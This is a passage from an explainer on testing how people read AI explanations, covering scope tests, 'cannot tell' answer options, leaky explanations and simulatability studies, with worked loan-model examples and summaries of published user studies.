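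Without maps, participants expected the AI to be right 73% of the time, although it was right on only about a third of these pictures. Seeing the maps improved their guesses about the AI's answer by about 14 percentage points when it was wrong, but made them slightly worse when it was right. The maps made people's guesses less accurate on 33 of the 89 pictures. The theory's predictions followed the same pattern and had a correlation of 0.86 with people's guesses across pictures.

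That correlation somewhat overstates the support for the theory, because the formula included people's measured starting beliefs. Stronger evidence is that the formula predicted better than those beliefs alone, and better than versions that compared the maps pixel by pixel or dropped Shepard's rule. But the drawings and guesses came from different people and the researchers compared averages, so the experiment does not show that any individual uses a map of her own. People may also have expected correct answers because they thought the AI was good at its job, not because they projected their own judgement onto it. The study did not test explanations given as tables or sentences, which the researchers say would need further work.

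Still, the theory suggests asking test readers for their own reasons before showing them the model's explanation. An investigator can ask a credit officer, for example, which inputs would have mattered to her. If she would have refused the loan because of the applicant's debts, and the explanation lists debts first, she may quickly conclude that the model reasons as she does.

Such agreement can hurt people's judgment. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024), 136 people judged an AI's answers to questions about short texts. They found highlighting made by people more helpful than highlighting made by software, but those who were more satisfied with the explanations and trusted the AI more tended to do worse at the task. The researchers had set the AI to be wrong half the time, so distrust helped more than it usually would. They suggest people may judge highlighting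 by whether it matches their own sense of what is relevant, and warn of "explanation confirmation bias".

### What a reader with no intuitions can learn

An overseer usually has to decide whether an output is right, which is a different task from predicting what the model will do. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) argue that explanations can help with that decision only if the reader already knows something about the subject. They call this knowledge "intuition" and include in it any belief the reader has about the task, true or false.

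They separate three things a reader might understand: the correct answer, the model's answer, and whether the two differ.

1. The software computes the explanation from the model alone. It has no access to the correct answer.
2. If the reader can't see the model's answer, the explanation can help her guess it, because both come from the same model.
3. If she can see the answer, she no longer needs to guess it. What she needs to know is whether it is correct.
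4. The model's answer is already the best that the model can give for this case. So the explanation contains no further information about the correct answer.
5. Without knowledge of her own to combine with the explanation, she therefore can't use it to judge whether the model is wrong. Her best policy is to accept every answer.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who knows no human language and has to sort articles by topic. If the software highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model associates this string of characters with the sports category, but not whether the article is about sport.

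A human reader can, because she can ask whether the highlighted input is relevant and whether it pushes the prediction in a sensible direction. For example, a credit officer who sees that a model counted a long employment history against an applicant has reason to be suspicious, but the alien would not. A human reader can also learn something new from an explanation. In one set of hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" was a sign of a fake. This makes sense once she knows that the fakes were about hotels in Chicago, and that people who invent a stay tend to name the city rather than a particular street.

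The fourth step is the easiest to dispute. A model may label a loan application "refuse" when the decision was close. If an explanation reveals this, even a reader who knows nothing about lending can infer that an error is more likely, as long as she knows that close calls are often wrong. The first step also excludes explanations that draw on sources other than the model, yet Chen and colleagues recommend these, for instance ones that report how often the model is right when it relies on a particular word. The argument therefore applies only to explanations that add nothing to a model's best answer, and it assumes that the reader uses the information she has rationally.

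Their experiment, which they say does not directly test the argument, asked 242 US adults to predict from a person's age and education whether he or she earned more than $50,000. Participants saw a prediction and were told which input mattered most to it, but the researchers had made up both. For 106 participants, the researchers labelled the inputs "feature A" and "feature B", which removed most of what they could have known about the task. These people agreed with the prediction 71% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw the real names.

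The size of that gap depends on the design, because half of the predictions went against what most people believe about income. A more informative comparison for explanations used the 70 people who held the expected beliefs, that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. When the prediction and the explanation both matched those beliefs, these people agreed with the prediction 91% of the time. When the explanation pointed to age instead, agreement with the same prediction fell to 84%. A reader's beliefs therefore affected how persuasive an explanation was, though much less than they affected her view of the prediction.

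Test readers who know nothing about lending may approve a model's mistakes because they have nothing to compare the explanation with. A loan officer might catch the same mistakes, but she might also reject a correct output because the reason given is unfamiliar to her.

### Culture

Readers also differ in what they expect an explanation to mention. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) draws on psychological studies of how people explain behavior. In the US and similar countries, people tended to mention internal factors, such as beliefs and character. In studies from India, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and China, people referred more to norms, roles and circumstances. Asked why a nurse helped a patient, someone with the first tendency might say she is kind, while someone with the second might say it is her job.

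Many AI explanations follow the first pattern, and some even use words like "thinks" or "knows" to describe the system. Peters and Carman suspect that such explanations suit some readers better than others. Their search found 206 studies published between 2012 and mid-2022 in which people responded to AI explanations. Most had only Western participants, did not consider cultural differences, and still drew conclusions about people in general.

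This is good evidence of a gap in the research, but it doesn't show that readers from different cultures misread AI explanations differently. Peters and Carman say that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet compared how readers from different cultures respond to the two kinds of explanation. The psychological studies concern explanations of human behavior, and people can prefer one kind of explanation without reading it correctly. People within a country also differ, and the paper warns against stereotyping readers by where they live.

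Rewording an explanation to suit a culture can also change its claims. In one of the paper's examples, a tutoring program's explanation is that it "thinks your current level matches" an exercise. The suggested alternative is that the exercise matched the level of most users at the same stage. This is a claim about other users, and it could be false even when the first wording is a fair account of what the program did. Anyone who tests two wordings on two groups should first check that both are faithful.

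### Recruiting readers and planning the comparison

An investigator can start by listing what the real overseers know, under four headings. The table shows a possible list for a bank's credit officers.

| Kind of knowledge | What to record about each reader | How the wrong readers could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Score on a short quiz, courses taken, and time spent using this type of explanation | Engineers assume that they can debug the model from its scores, which the officers would never try |
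| Domain | The inputs she would weigh most in a few sample cases, and in which direction | Students accept a wrong refusal because they have no view on what makes a loan risky |
| Organisation | What she takes key words in the explanation to mean, and which exceptions she applies | Officers from another bank read "referred" as a refusal, but here it means a second check |
| Culture | Languages, where she has studied and worked, and how she would explain a sample decision to a colleague | Readers from head office expect reasons about the applicant, but officers abroad expect reasons about rules |

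The best test readers are the overseers. If there are too few, the next best are people who recently left the job, then people who do the same job elsewhere, though the latter will lack some of the organisation's knowledge. If most of the credit officers have never used feature-importance scores, most of the test readers should be new to them too. The developer's colleagues can help find a broken screen or a confusing question, but their results should not count towards the misreading rate. Results from a language model told to play a credit officer should not count either, unless someone has checked its readings against real officers' readings of the same explanations.

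Job titles are a poor guide to what people know. Ehsan and colleagues assessed what people knew with a knowledge test, self-ratings, and a question about whether they had taken an AI class. A bank could adapt this by asking each reader for a few facts about lending and for definitions of the words on the screen.

Asking readers about their intuitions can influence their later answers. In the income experiment, only people who saw the inputs' real names answered questions about their beliefs first, so those questions may have contributed to the difference between the groups. It is safer to ask every reader the same questions, about cases that aren't in the test and preferably some days before it.

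The investigator should decide which groups to compare, and what will count as a misreading, before anyone sees an explanation. Otherwise the investigator can easily search through four kinds of background until one happens to show a difference. Kaur and colleagues registered eight outcomes and their planned comparisons before analysing their survey. Background may also not matter. In one test with reasoning text, it did not predict who succeeded.

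People who have one kind of knowledge often have others too. If engineers read an explanation better than credit officers, the reason could be their AI training, their comfort with charts or the time they had to spare. Investigators can't assign people to professions, but they can randomly assign explanations within each profession. For example, half of the officers and half of the engineers could see a list of scores, and the rest could see an ICE curve. If the curve reduces misreadings among officers, that result doesn't depend on officers and engineers being similar.

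Such a comparison shows less when the groups are small. If six of 20 officers and ten of 20 engineers misread a list, the gap could easily be due to chance. A bank with only eight officers is better off testing all eight and examining each misreading separately than adding 100 students, because the more precise figure would mostly describe the students.

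## Testing whether readers know what an explanation cannot tell them

Investigators have to define what counts as a misreading before they see readers' answers, by writing down which inferences the explanation can support. Otherwise they will be tempted to excuse answers that sound reasonable, as most out-of-scope inferences do.

### Writing down the scope

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, describe each type of explanation under three headings. Its purpose is the information it should communicate. Its mechanism is how the software produces it, along with the assumptions behind that process. Its boundaries are the conclusions a reader can't validly draw from it, including mistakes that earlier readers have made. The researchers wrote these descriptions for a chatbot that answers questions about explanations, but an investigator can build a test on them too. For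 a bank's list of importance scores, the description might read:

- Purpose: to show how far each input pushed this applicant's score up or down.
- Mechanism: the software compares the applicant with an average applicant and divides the difference between their scores among the inputs.
- Boundaries: the list doesn't show what would happen if the applicant's details changed, or which inputs matter most for other people.

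What an explanation can't show depends on how the software computes it. For the list, the software never tries a different income for this applicant, so the list can't show what a different income would do. For an ICE curve, the software does try different incomes, but it doesn't compare the applicant with an average one, so the curve can't show how much his present income contributed to his score.

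Xuan and colleagues took four questions that a loan applicant might ask and marked which each type of explanation can answer. The table follows their marking, with one restriction in the bottom right-hand cell.

| Question | Local feature importance | Counterfactual explanation | ICE curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs mattered most to this score? | Yes | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| Did this input's present value help or hurt? | Yes | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
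| Would raising this input help, if the others stayed the same? | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Yes |
| What should the applicant change to reach a given score? | Cannot tell | Yes | Yes, if changing one input is enough |

All three types describe a single applicant, so none of them shows whether the same answers hold for anyone else.

The restriction is there because the effects of two changes don't always add up. Suppose a model approves a loan only if income and time in the job are each above some threshold, and an applicant falls short on both. His ICE curve for each input is flat because changing one alone achieves nothing, but changing both would get him the loan. The participants Xuan and colleagues interviewed assumed they could add up the effects from separate curves, which works for some models but not for this one.

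The counterfactual column also needs some care, because a counterfactual explanation shows only the effect of the exact change it describes. If an applicant would have been approved with an income of £35,000 instead of £30,000, readers can tell that this rise helps, but not what would happen at £32,000 or £50,000. If the explanation changes income and debt together, they can't tell what either change would do alone.

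When people disagree about a cell, they can try to think of two models that would produce identical explanations but require different answers to the question. If such models exist, no reader can get the answer from the explanation.

### The same score from two models

A simple model can illustrate the loan applicant's mistake of thinking that a negative score means "raise this." The model adds up a separate amount for each input, and one input, *x*, adds −(*x* − 5)². This amount is highest when *x* is 5 and falls on either side. In an additive model like this, an input's importance is the amount it adds for this applicant minus the average amount it adds across a set of background cases. If there are two background cases, with *x* values of 3 and 7, *x* adds −4 in each, so the average is −4.

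An applicant whose value is 8 gets −9 from this input, so the input's importance is −9 − (−4) = −5. He sees the −5, thinks his value is too low, and raises it to 9. The input then adds −16, and his total score falls by 7. If he had lowered his value to 5 instead, the input would have added 0 and his score would have risen by 9.

A second model, in which the same input adds ½(*x* − 7.5)², gives him the same importance score and makes his conclusion correct.

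| | Input adds −(*x* − 5)² | Input adds ½(*x* − 7.5)² |
|---|---|---|
| Amounts for the background values 3 and 7 | −4 and −4 | 10.125 and 0.125 |
| Average of those amounts | −4 | 5.125 |
| Amount at the applicant's value, 8 | −9 | 0.125 |
| Importance shown to the applicant | −5 | −5 |
| Amount at 9 | −16 | 1.125 |
| Effect of going from 8 to 9 | Score falls by 7 | Score rises by 1 |

The applicant knows his own value and the importance score. Both are the same in the two models, and so are the background values, so the right answer to "Would raising the input help?" is "cannot tell from this explanation".

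Reading importance off an ICE curve is the opposite mistake, and it is wrong for the same kind of reason. In the first model, the curve is flat at 5, but the importance there is 0 − (−4) = 4. At 7, the curve is falling steeply, but the importance is zero. Someone who ranks inputs by the steepness of their curves would wrongly put this one near the bottom at 5 and near the top at 7. They could calculate the importance from the curve if they also had the background cases and knew that the model was additive, but an ICE chart normally includes neither piece of information.

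### Offering "cannot tell" as an answer

Once an explanation's scope is written down, the test is simple to build. Readers see the explanation and answer questions, some within its scope and some outside it. Every question includes the option "cannot tell from this explanation", which is the right answer to all the questions outside the scope.

Xuan and colleagues used ten questions in their version, five about each of two new applicants. Participants who saw a list of importance scores, for instance, had to say which two factors had the biggest impact on the applicant's score, which is inside the explanation's scope. They also had to say whether the score would rise or fall if the number of loans increased and nothing else changed, which is outside it. For participants who saw an ICE curve, the second question is inside the scope and the first is outside it. An investigator comparing two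 types of explanation can therefore ask both groups the same questions, and participants can't tell from the wording which ones are answerable.

A researcher should report separate scores for questions inside and outside the explanation's scope, because a single total can mislead. For example, if six of ten questions are outside the scope, a participant who chooses "cannot tell" every time will score 60% without reading anything.

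The format comes from an earlier study by Xuan, Small and colleagues, *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*. They recruited 200 online workers in the UK, most of whom reported little or no knowledge of machine learning. Participants read about software that used measurements such as glucose level and body mass index (BMI) to predict whether someone had a high or low risk of a chronic disease. The researchers gave each participant one of two kinds of model, logistic regression or a decision tree, both simple enough to inspect completely. They could therefore be sure that every explanation was faithful and that any errors came from how participants read it.

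Each participant saw four types of explanation, in random order:

- a feature-importance chart, which in this study showed how much the model relied on each input overall, not for one person
- a decision surface, which shows how one person's prediction changes as two inputs vary
- a counterfactual explanation
- the model itself, as an equation or a tree

Each explanation covered a different disease and patient, so participants couldn't carry over what they had learned. For each one, they judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation", and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Only one of the two statements could be judged true or false from the explanation. For example, after a counterfactual that changed glucose and BMI, the other statement was that those two factors had influenced this person's result the most.

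Participants judged the settled statement correctly 85% of the time for the decision surface, 68% for feature importance, 53% for the counterfactual and 50% for the model itself. They did worse on the unsettled statements, scoring 39% for the counterfactual and significantly lower for the other three types. Random guessing among the three answers would score 33%.

People who did well on the settled statements were not significantly better at recognising the unsettled ones. A developer who tests only whether people can read a chart may therefore find that they can, without learning what else they conclude from it.

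Confidence wasn't a reliable sign of being right either. On the settled statements, people who were right were more confident than people who were wrong. On the unsettled ones, people who wrongly answered "true" or "false" were more confident than people who were right for feature importance and for the model itself. For the other two types, the difference wasn't significant.

Xuan and colleagues also conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are more likely to mislead, but their evidence for this is weaker. Feature importance and the decision surface were easy to read and led to more unsupported conclusions than the counterfactual did. But the model itself was hard to read, and people were not statistically significantly better at recognising its limits than those of the two easy charts. The statements also differed between explanation types, and some may have been more tempting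 than others.

### How readers get an answer anyway

A multiple-choice test shows that people answer questions they should decline, but not how they arrive at those answers. In the first stage of their 2026 study, Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card and had no formal training in machine learning. The researchers told them about an applicant, Alex, who had asked for a higher credit limit. An AI system had given him a score of 31, and he needed 50.

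Participants saw a list of importance scores, a counterfactual explanation and a set of ICE curves, one at a time. They had two minutes to look at each, then answered the four questions in the scope table using only that explanation and said how they had reached each answer.

Participants generally read the answer correctly when an explanation contained it, but they rarely pointed out that an answer was missing. The table shows how many of the nine participants drew each unsupported conclusion.

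| Explanation | Unsupported conclusion about | Participants | What they assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local feature importance | Whether raising an input would help | 4 | The size and sign of its score show what a change would do |
| Local feature importance | What to change | 3 | The signs show which way to move each input |
| Counterfactual | Which inputs mattered most | 7 | The inputs in the smallest set of changes are the important ones |
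| Counterfactual | Whether a value helped or hurt | 4 | If an input has to go up, its present value must have hurt |
| Counterfactual | Whether raising an input would help | 1 | The effect continues in the same direction |
| ICE curves | Which inputs mattered most | 9 | A steeper or larger curve means a more important input |
| ICE curves | Whether a value helped or hurt | 6 | The height of the curve at that value shows its contribution |
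| ICE curves | What would happen to other applicants | 9 | The same trends apply to everyone |

One participant looked at three negative importance scores and reasoned that "their values were low and we need to increase them". Another ranked the rate of on-time payments first because its curve was the steepest. Both had a theory of how the chart worked and applied it consistently, rather than guessing.

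The interview probably encouraged these assumptions. Asking "Which three features had the biggest impact?" implies that the chart contains the answer, and on Grice's account a cooperative interviewer would hardly ask a question the chart couldn't answer. But the wording of the interview questions can't be the whole reason, because the 200 people in the earlier study had "cannot infer" as an option each time and mostly didn't choose it. Nine interviews also can't show how common these assumptions are, although the researchers stopped at nine because later participants were adding little new.

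Xuan and colleagues call these *leaky explanations*, after the "leaky abstractions" of software development. An abstraction hides how something works so that programmers don't have to think about it, and it leaks when they need to know the hidden details. An explanation likewise hides how the software produced it. This does no harm if the reader asks a question the explanation can answer. But if the explanation can't answer her question, she needs the hidden details to realise that, and since she doesn't have them, she invents them.

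The first participant's advice to increase low values with negative importance scores would have been sound if the model had simply multiplied each input by a fixed weight and added up the results. An input's importance would then be its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. If the value was below average and the importance was negative, the weight would have to be positive, so raising the input would help. But Alex's score came from a neural network, which needn't behave like that, and she couldn't have told from the list of importance scores which kind of model was used.

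On this account, the same chart can be leaky for one question and good for another. The account also suggests that adding the missing information may not be enough, because readers don't know they are missing anything. Later stages of the interviews supported this, as neither a dashboard of all three explanations nor a chatbot reliably changed people's minds.

### What people expect an explanation to contain

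Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, offer a theory of which gaps people fill. They draw on psychological research into how people explain each other's behaviour, and argue that readers tend to treat an AI system as an actor with a view of the world. Their example is a self-driving car that hits a wall. Debris on its camera caused it to misidentify a 20 km/h sign as a 50 km/h sign, so it was going too fast when it hit a bump that it couldn't detect. A complete explanation of the crash has four parts:

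- a contrast case, which is the alternative that the explanation compares the event with, such as the car staying on the road
- intent causes, which are the facts that shaped the actor's view of the world, here the debris
- intentionality, which is that view itself, here the car's "belief" that the limit was 50 and its "desire" to drive at that speed
- external causes, which contributed to the event without affecting the actor's view, here the bump

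If an explanation is missing a part, readers fill it in from their own experience and may get it wrong. Jacovi and colleagues examined a wide range of explanation methods and found that each lacked at least one part.

The contrast case is probably the most useful of the four for someone describing an explanation's scope. A list of importance scores explains why Alex got 31 rather than the average applicant's score. Alex wants to know why he got 31 rather than 50, and if the chart isn't labeled with its comparison, he is likely to assume it answers his question. In the worked example, the score of −5 compares a value of 8 with values of 3 and 7, but the applicant read it as comparing 8 with 9.

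The paper is a conceptual analysis and doesn't test whether people given all four parts draw sounder conclusions. Talk of a model's beliefs could also easily create new misreadings. The paper's standard for a successful explanation differs from the one in a scope test. Jacovi and colleagues count an explanation as effective if the reader's understanding is coherent, meaning that a reasonable search finds no contradiction between that understanding and the system's further behaviour. By that standard, an officer who wrongly reads "raise this" into a score has no problem until she meets a case where raising it fails, which may not happen for months. A scope test can catch her mistake on the first day because it checks whether the explanation supports her conclusion, not whether the conclusion has held up so far.

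### Feeling that one has understood

Psychologists have found that, for everyday devices, asking people how well they understand is a poor substitute for testing them. People overestimate how well they understand a bicycle or a crossbow, and they lower their estimate when someone asks them to explain how it works. This overconfidence is known as the *illusion of explanatory depth*.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people reading AI explanations. Forty participants worked with a moderator and 107 worked alone online. Most said they had no practical knowledge of AI. Participants acted as private lenders and saw a table of 16 loan requests with an AI's estimate of each borrower's risk of default. Coloured shading showed how much each entry had raised or lowered the estimate. Participants rated their understanding of the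 AI on a seven-point scale after exploring the table, after writing an explanation of how the AI worked, after answering eight questions about what it would predict, and after seeing their results. The online group also gave a rating at the start, after seeing only the predictions.

| Average self-rating, out of 7 | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | Not measured | 4.33 |
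| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing their own account | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

After seeing their results, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group gave a lower rating than they had after exploring the explanations. They had reason to, since the two groups averaged 2.85 and 2.66 correct answers out of eight, respectively, and guessing would have produced 1.86.

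The study had no comparison group, and a poor test result would lower most people's opinion of their own understanding, whether or not an illusion had raised it. The test was also demanding, because the explanations covered individual loans and the questions were about new ones. The timing of the drops is more informative. Taking the test didn't lower people's ratings in either group, so they could struggle through eight questions without noticing. Writing an explanation lowered ratings in the moderated group, but not significantly in the online group, where people also spent less time on it. An investigator therefore shouldn't expect overseers to discover their misreadings just by taking a test, and has to show them which answers were wrong.

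### How the test can mislead

Guessing is the easiest problem to deal with. A reader who picks at random on four questions with three options each has a 41% chance of getting at least half of them right. With twelve questions and four options each, that chance falls to about 5%. The investigator can also ask for a reason after each answer, as the interviewers did. This separates credit officers who answer "cannot tell" because they understand that the list doesn't show what a change would do from those who give the same answer because the chart is too small to read.

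People may also overuse the option, either to be safe or because they have worked out what the test is about. Xuan and colleagues checked for this in the earlier study and found that participants did not choose "cannot infer" by default. They chose it 1.875 times on average, although it was the right answer to four of the eight questions. An average doesn't show whether they chose it for the right questions, so it is better to compare how often a reader chooses it outside the explanation's scope with how often she chooses it inside. An officer who answers "cannot tell" to five of six questions outside the scope and none of four inside it knows which questions the explanation can answer. If she gives that answer to five of six and three of four, she is mostly being cautious.

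Even careful readers may be more careful in the test than at work, because the no-answer option reminds them that some questions can't be answered, and nothing on their usual screen does that. Their test results therefore probably overestimate how well they read explanations when busy at work. One way to check is to ask some officers to write a short note advising the applicant before they see any test questions. An officer who writes "increase your income" because of a negative score has made the unsupported inference without being prompted.

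Experienced overseers may answer from what they already know instead of from the explanation. A credit officer may say that paying on time would raise the score because she has never seen a credit model in which it didn't. She may well be right about the model, but her answer will still be marked wrong. Telling her to answer "based only on this explanation" helps, but it means setting aside knowledge that she is supposed to use in her job. The investigator can instead ask separately what she thinks would happen and whether the explanation shows it. If she answers "it would go up" and "no, I know that from other cases", she hasn't misread the explanation.

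Finally, the test depends on a correct answer key, and even experts can write a doubtful one. In the earlier study, some participants saw the complete equation of the logistic regression model. The key gave "cannot tell" as the answer to the statement that increasing a person's blood pressure and BMI would decrease the predicted risk. Yet anyone with the equation can calculate the effect of any particular change. The answer was presumably uncertain because the two inputs pulled in opposite directions and the statement didn't give the amounts. A participant who chose "cannot tell" had noticed that the statement was vague, not that the explanation was limited. To catch such questions, two people who know the system should write answer keys separately, and the investigator should drop any question on which they differ.

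Free-text explanations will cause the most disagreement. An importance score has a formula that determines what it can and can't show, but a sentence such as "refused because of short employment history" has no formula. If a language model wrote the sentence, there may be no evidence that employment history affected the decision. On a strict view, the sentence then supports no conclusion about the cause, and the answer to nearly every interesting question is "cannot tell". On a looser view, it supports the conclusion that employment history mattered, but not how much. To choose between these views, the investigator needs evidence about the system beyond the sentence itself, for instance from changing the employment history and seeing whether the decision changes.

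Until he has it, he can test narrower questions about what the text leaves open. In the invented customer database case, he could show Ana the report "Removed 412 stale records" and ask whether the agent removed only records that a newer one had replaced. The correct answer is "cannot tell from this explanation", and she and the agent's developers could agree on that without knowing anything about how the agent works.

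## Testing whether readers can predict the model

A scope test needs experts to agree on what an explanation supports, which is hard when the explanation is free text. A prediction test instead gets its answer key from running the model. A reader sees how the model handled one case and predicts what it will do with another. The test measures *simulatability*, which is how much an explanation changes a person's ability to predict the model's outputs.

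A bank could test its credit officers like this:

1. Show an officer an application and the model's decision, such as a refusal.
2. Change one or two details of the application and ask what the model would decide now.
3. Show her the explanation of the original refusal and ask the same question again.
4. Run the model on the changed application and mark both of her predictions.

After enough cases and officers, the investigator subtracts one accuracy from the other:

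$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{with}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{without}}$$

The subtraction matters because an officer can often predict the model without any explanation, either from what she knows about lending or by assuming that it will decide the same way again. If officers get 60% right without the explanation and 72% with it, the gain is 12 points. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also divide the gain by the room there was for improvement:

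$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{with}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{accuracy}_{\text{without}}}$$

Here that is 12 out of a possible 40 points, or 30%. Going from 90% to 93% would also count as 30%.

### Why the input has to change

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) used two kinds of prediction test to compare five kinds of explanation, and found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases. In one of them, LIME, which fits a simple model to the cases around a prediction, helped people predict classifications of tabular data. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict how helpful the explanations were.

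Written explanations often contain the answer. A reader who has seen "so the answer is no" can predict the answer to the original question without understanding anything. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, therefore tested written explanations only on changed versions of the original question. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. GPT-4 failed a check of this kind. It said that a BLT would be hard to get in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork for religious reasons, but it answered "no" when asked whether pork belly would be hard to find there.

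Chen and colleagues score an explanation on two measures. Precision is the share of changed questions on which the reader's inference matches the model's answer:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\left[h(x') = o(x')\right]$$

*C\** is the set of changed questions that the reader can answer from the explanation, *h(x′)* is the answer she infers, and *o(x′)* is the model's actual answer. Questions she can't answer from the explanation drop out. An explanation could therefore score well by supporting only a few safe inferences, so the second measure, generality, rewards explanations that apply to more varied questions:

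$$\text{generality} = 1 - \text{average similarity between pairs of questions in } C^*$$

For yes-or-no questions, Chen and colleagues found a precision of about 80%. Explanations that people judged more plausible were not more precise, so training a model to write explanations people like may not make it more predictable. However, the researchers did not ask what readers would have predicted without the explanations, so readers may have been able to make some of the correct predictions without them.

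### More confident, but hardly more accurate

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) included that comparison. The 28 volunteers were university students, most of whom used language models often but knew little about research on explaining AI. They predicted how GPT-4, called "the robot" in the study, would answer yes-or-no questions. Their instructions were to guess the robot's answer even if they thought that answer was wrong.

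The test used 50 original questions, each with seven changed versions. One original question asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and GPT-4 had answered "no". A changed version asked whether they could if someone modified them to the size, shape and weight of standard pins. Participants first predicted GPT-4's answer to a changed version without seeing an explanation. They then read GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and predicted again. The explanation was either reasoning text or a justification written after the answer.

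Language models wrote three of the seven versions freely. The researchers based the other four on Grice's maxims, for example by adding background facts or replacing "all" with "some". The table shows how often participants were right. Each percentage is based on 100 predictions, except those in the last row.

| How the question changed | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Freely, by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
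| Freely, by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Freely, by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| An "if" clause reversed an assumption, as with the Oscars | 36% | 40% |
| Background facts added | 76% | 82% |
| A key word replaced by a related one | 76% | 80% |
| A word of degree or quantity changed | 82% | 84% |
| All questions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose by only two percentage points, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. If the predictions were independent, the standard error of that difference would be

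$$\sqrt{\frac{0.614 \times 0.386}{700} + \frac{0.634 \times 0.366}{700}} \approx 0.026$$

The gain is smaller than one standard error, so it can't be distinguished from noise. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of about three points to a gain of about seven. Yet according to the abstract, explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy" for people as well as for language models.

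The predictions were not really independent, because 28 people made them about 50 questions, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Comparing each person's two predictions on the same question might reduce the uncertainty, but Hong and Roth don't report how many predictions changed in each direction. Noise can't easily explain the 1.17 rise in confidence. Even if the ratings had been as spread out as the scale allows, the standard error would be about 0.11, again assuming independence.

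Confidence may also have risen partly because everyone was seeing each question for the second time, having first seen it without an explanation. An investigator can control for this by giving the explanation to a randomly chosen half of the readers, or by having some readers answer twice without seeing it.

The study's written guidelines may also have caused some misreading. In one place they describe the explanation as the robot's reasoning for the follow-up question, although GPT-4 wrote it about the original question. Anyone who took that description literally had good reason to be confident.

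Participants wrote a short reason for each prediction, and these reasons show how explanations helped or misled them. People did well when the explanation contained a criterion they could apply to the new question. In other cases, a detail led them to abandon a correct prediction. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant whose earlier prediction had been right wrongly concluded that "police officers will be judged dangerous". The comparison supported an answer about mail carriers, but the participant treated it as a rule about how the robot judges other jobs.

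*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know (2024)* found a similar problem when people judged whether a model's answers were correct, which is closer to an overseer's usual task. Participants read answers with the model's standard explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The model's own confidence matched how often the answers were right much more closely than the participants' estimates did. On multiple-choice questions, people's main error was overestimating the model's accuracy.

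A prediction test should therefore record confidence as well as accuracy. If an explanation makes officers much more confident in their predictions but no more accurate, they are likely to check fewer of the model's decisions, and the bank would be better off without the explanation.

The test also needs enough predictions to detect a gain in accuracy. Starting from 61.4% accuracy, and again treating predictions as independent, an investigator would need roughly 9,200 predictions in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gain, but only about 350 for a ten-point gain. Most organisations can therefore detect a large benefit from an explanation, but not a small one.

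### Language models as readers

Few researchers can collect 9,200 predictions from people, so most recent studies have used language models as the readers. Mayne and colleagues report the most favourable results. They tested explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and income. Each changed case was another real record from the same dataset, and it differed from the original in at most two respects. Five language models, at least three of which were also among the 18, predicted each model's answers to the changed cases.

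Every model's explanations helped readers predict its behavior. The gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or from 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. But for the models whose rates the paper lists, about 6% to 15% of explanations left all five readers with the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing the principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and the women.

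Mayne and colleagues also gave the readers explanations from a different model that had given the same answer. The normalised gain was still between 88% and 95% as large as with the model's own explanations, depending on the model family. The readers therefore learned mostly about the task, such as which symptoms point to heart disease, and only a little about the particular model.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found the same when they compared types of explanation. Three small language models answered questions about short passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The table shows how much each type of explanation increased the share of answers GPT-5 mini predicted exactly.

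| Explanation | Gain in percentage points, across three models |
|---|---|
| Reasoning text | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The sentence that most influenced the answer, in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The most influential part of the passage, reworded fluently by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential single words, in a fixed template | −1.1 to 0.6 |

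Fluency added little. Reasoning text did best, but it also helped predict models that had not written it. Llama 3's reasoning gave GPT-5 mini a gain of 24.0 points when predicting Llama 3 itself and an average gain of 18.2 points when predicting the other two models. Some reasoning text may also have given the answer away. In one of the paper's examples, the question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning text already stated that the passage did not mention that office, so GPT-5 mini only had to repeat this.

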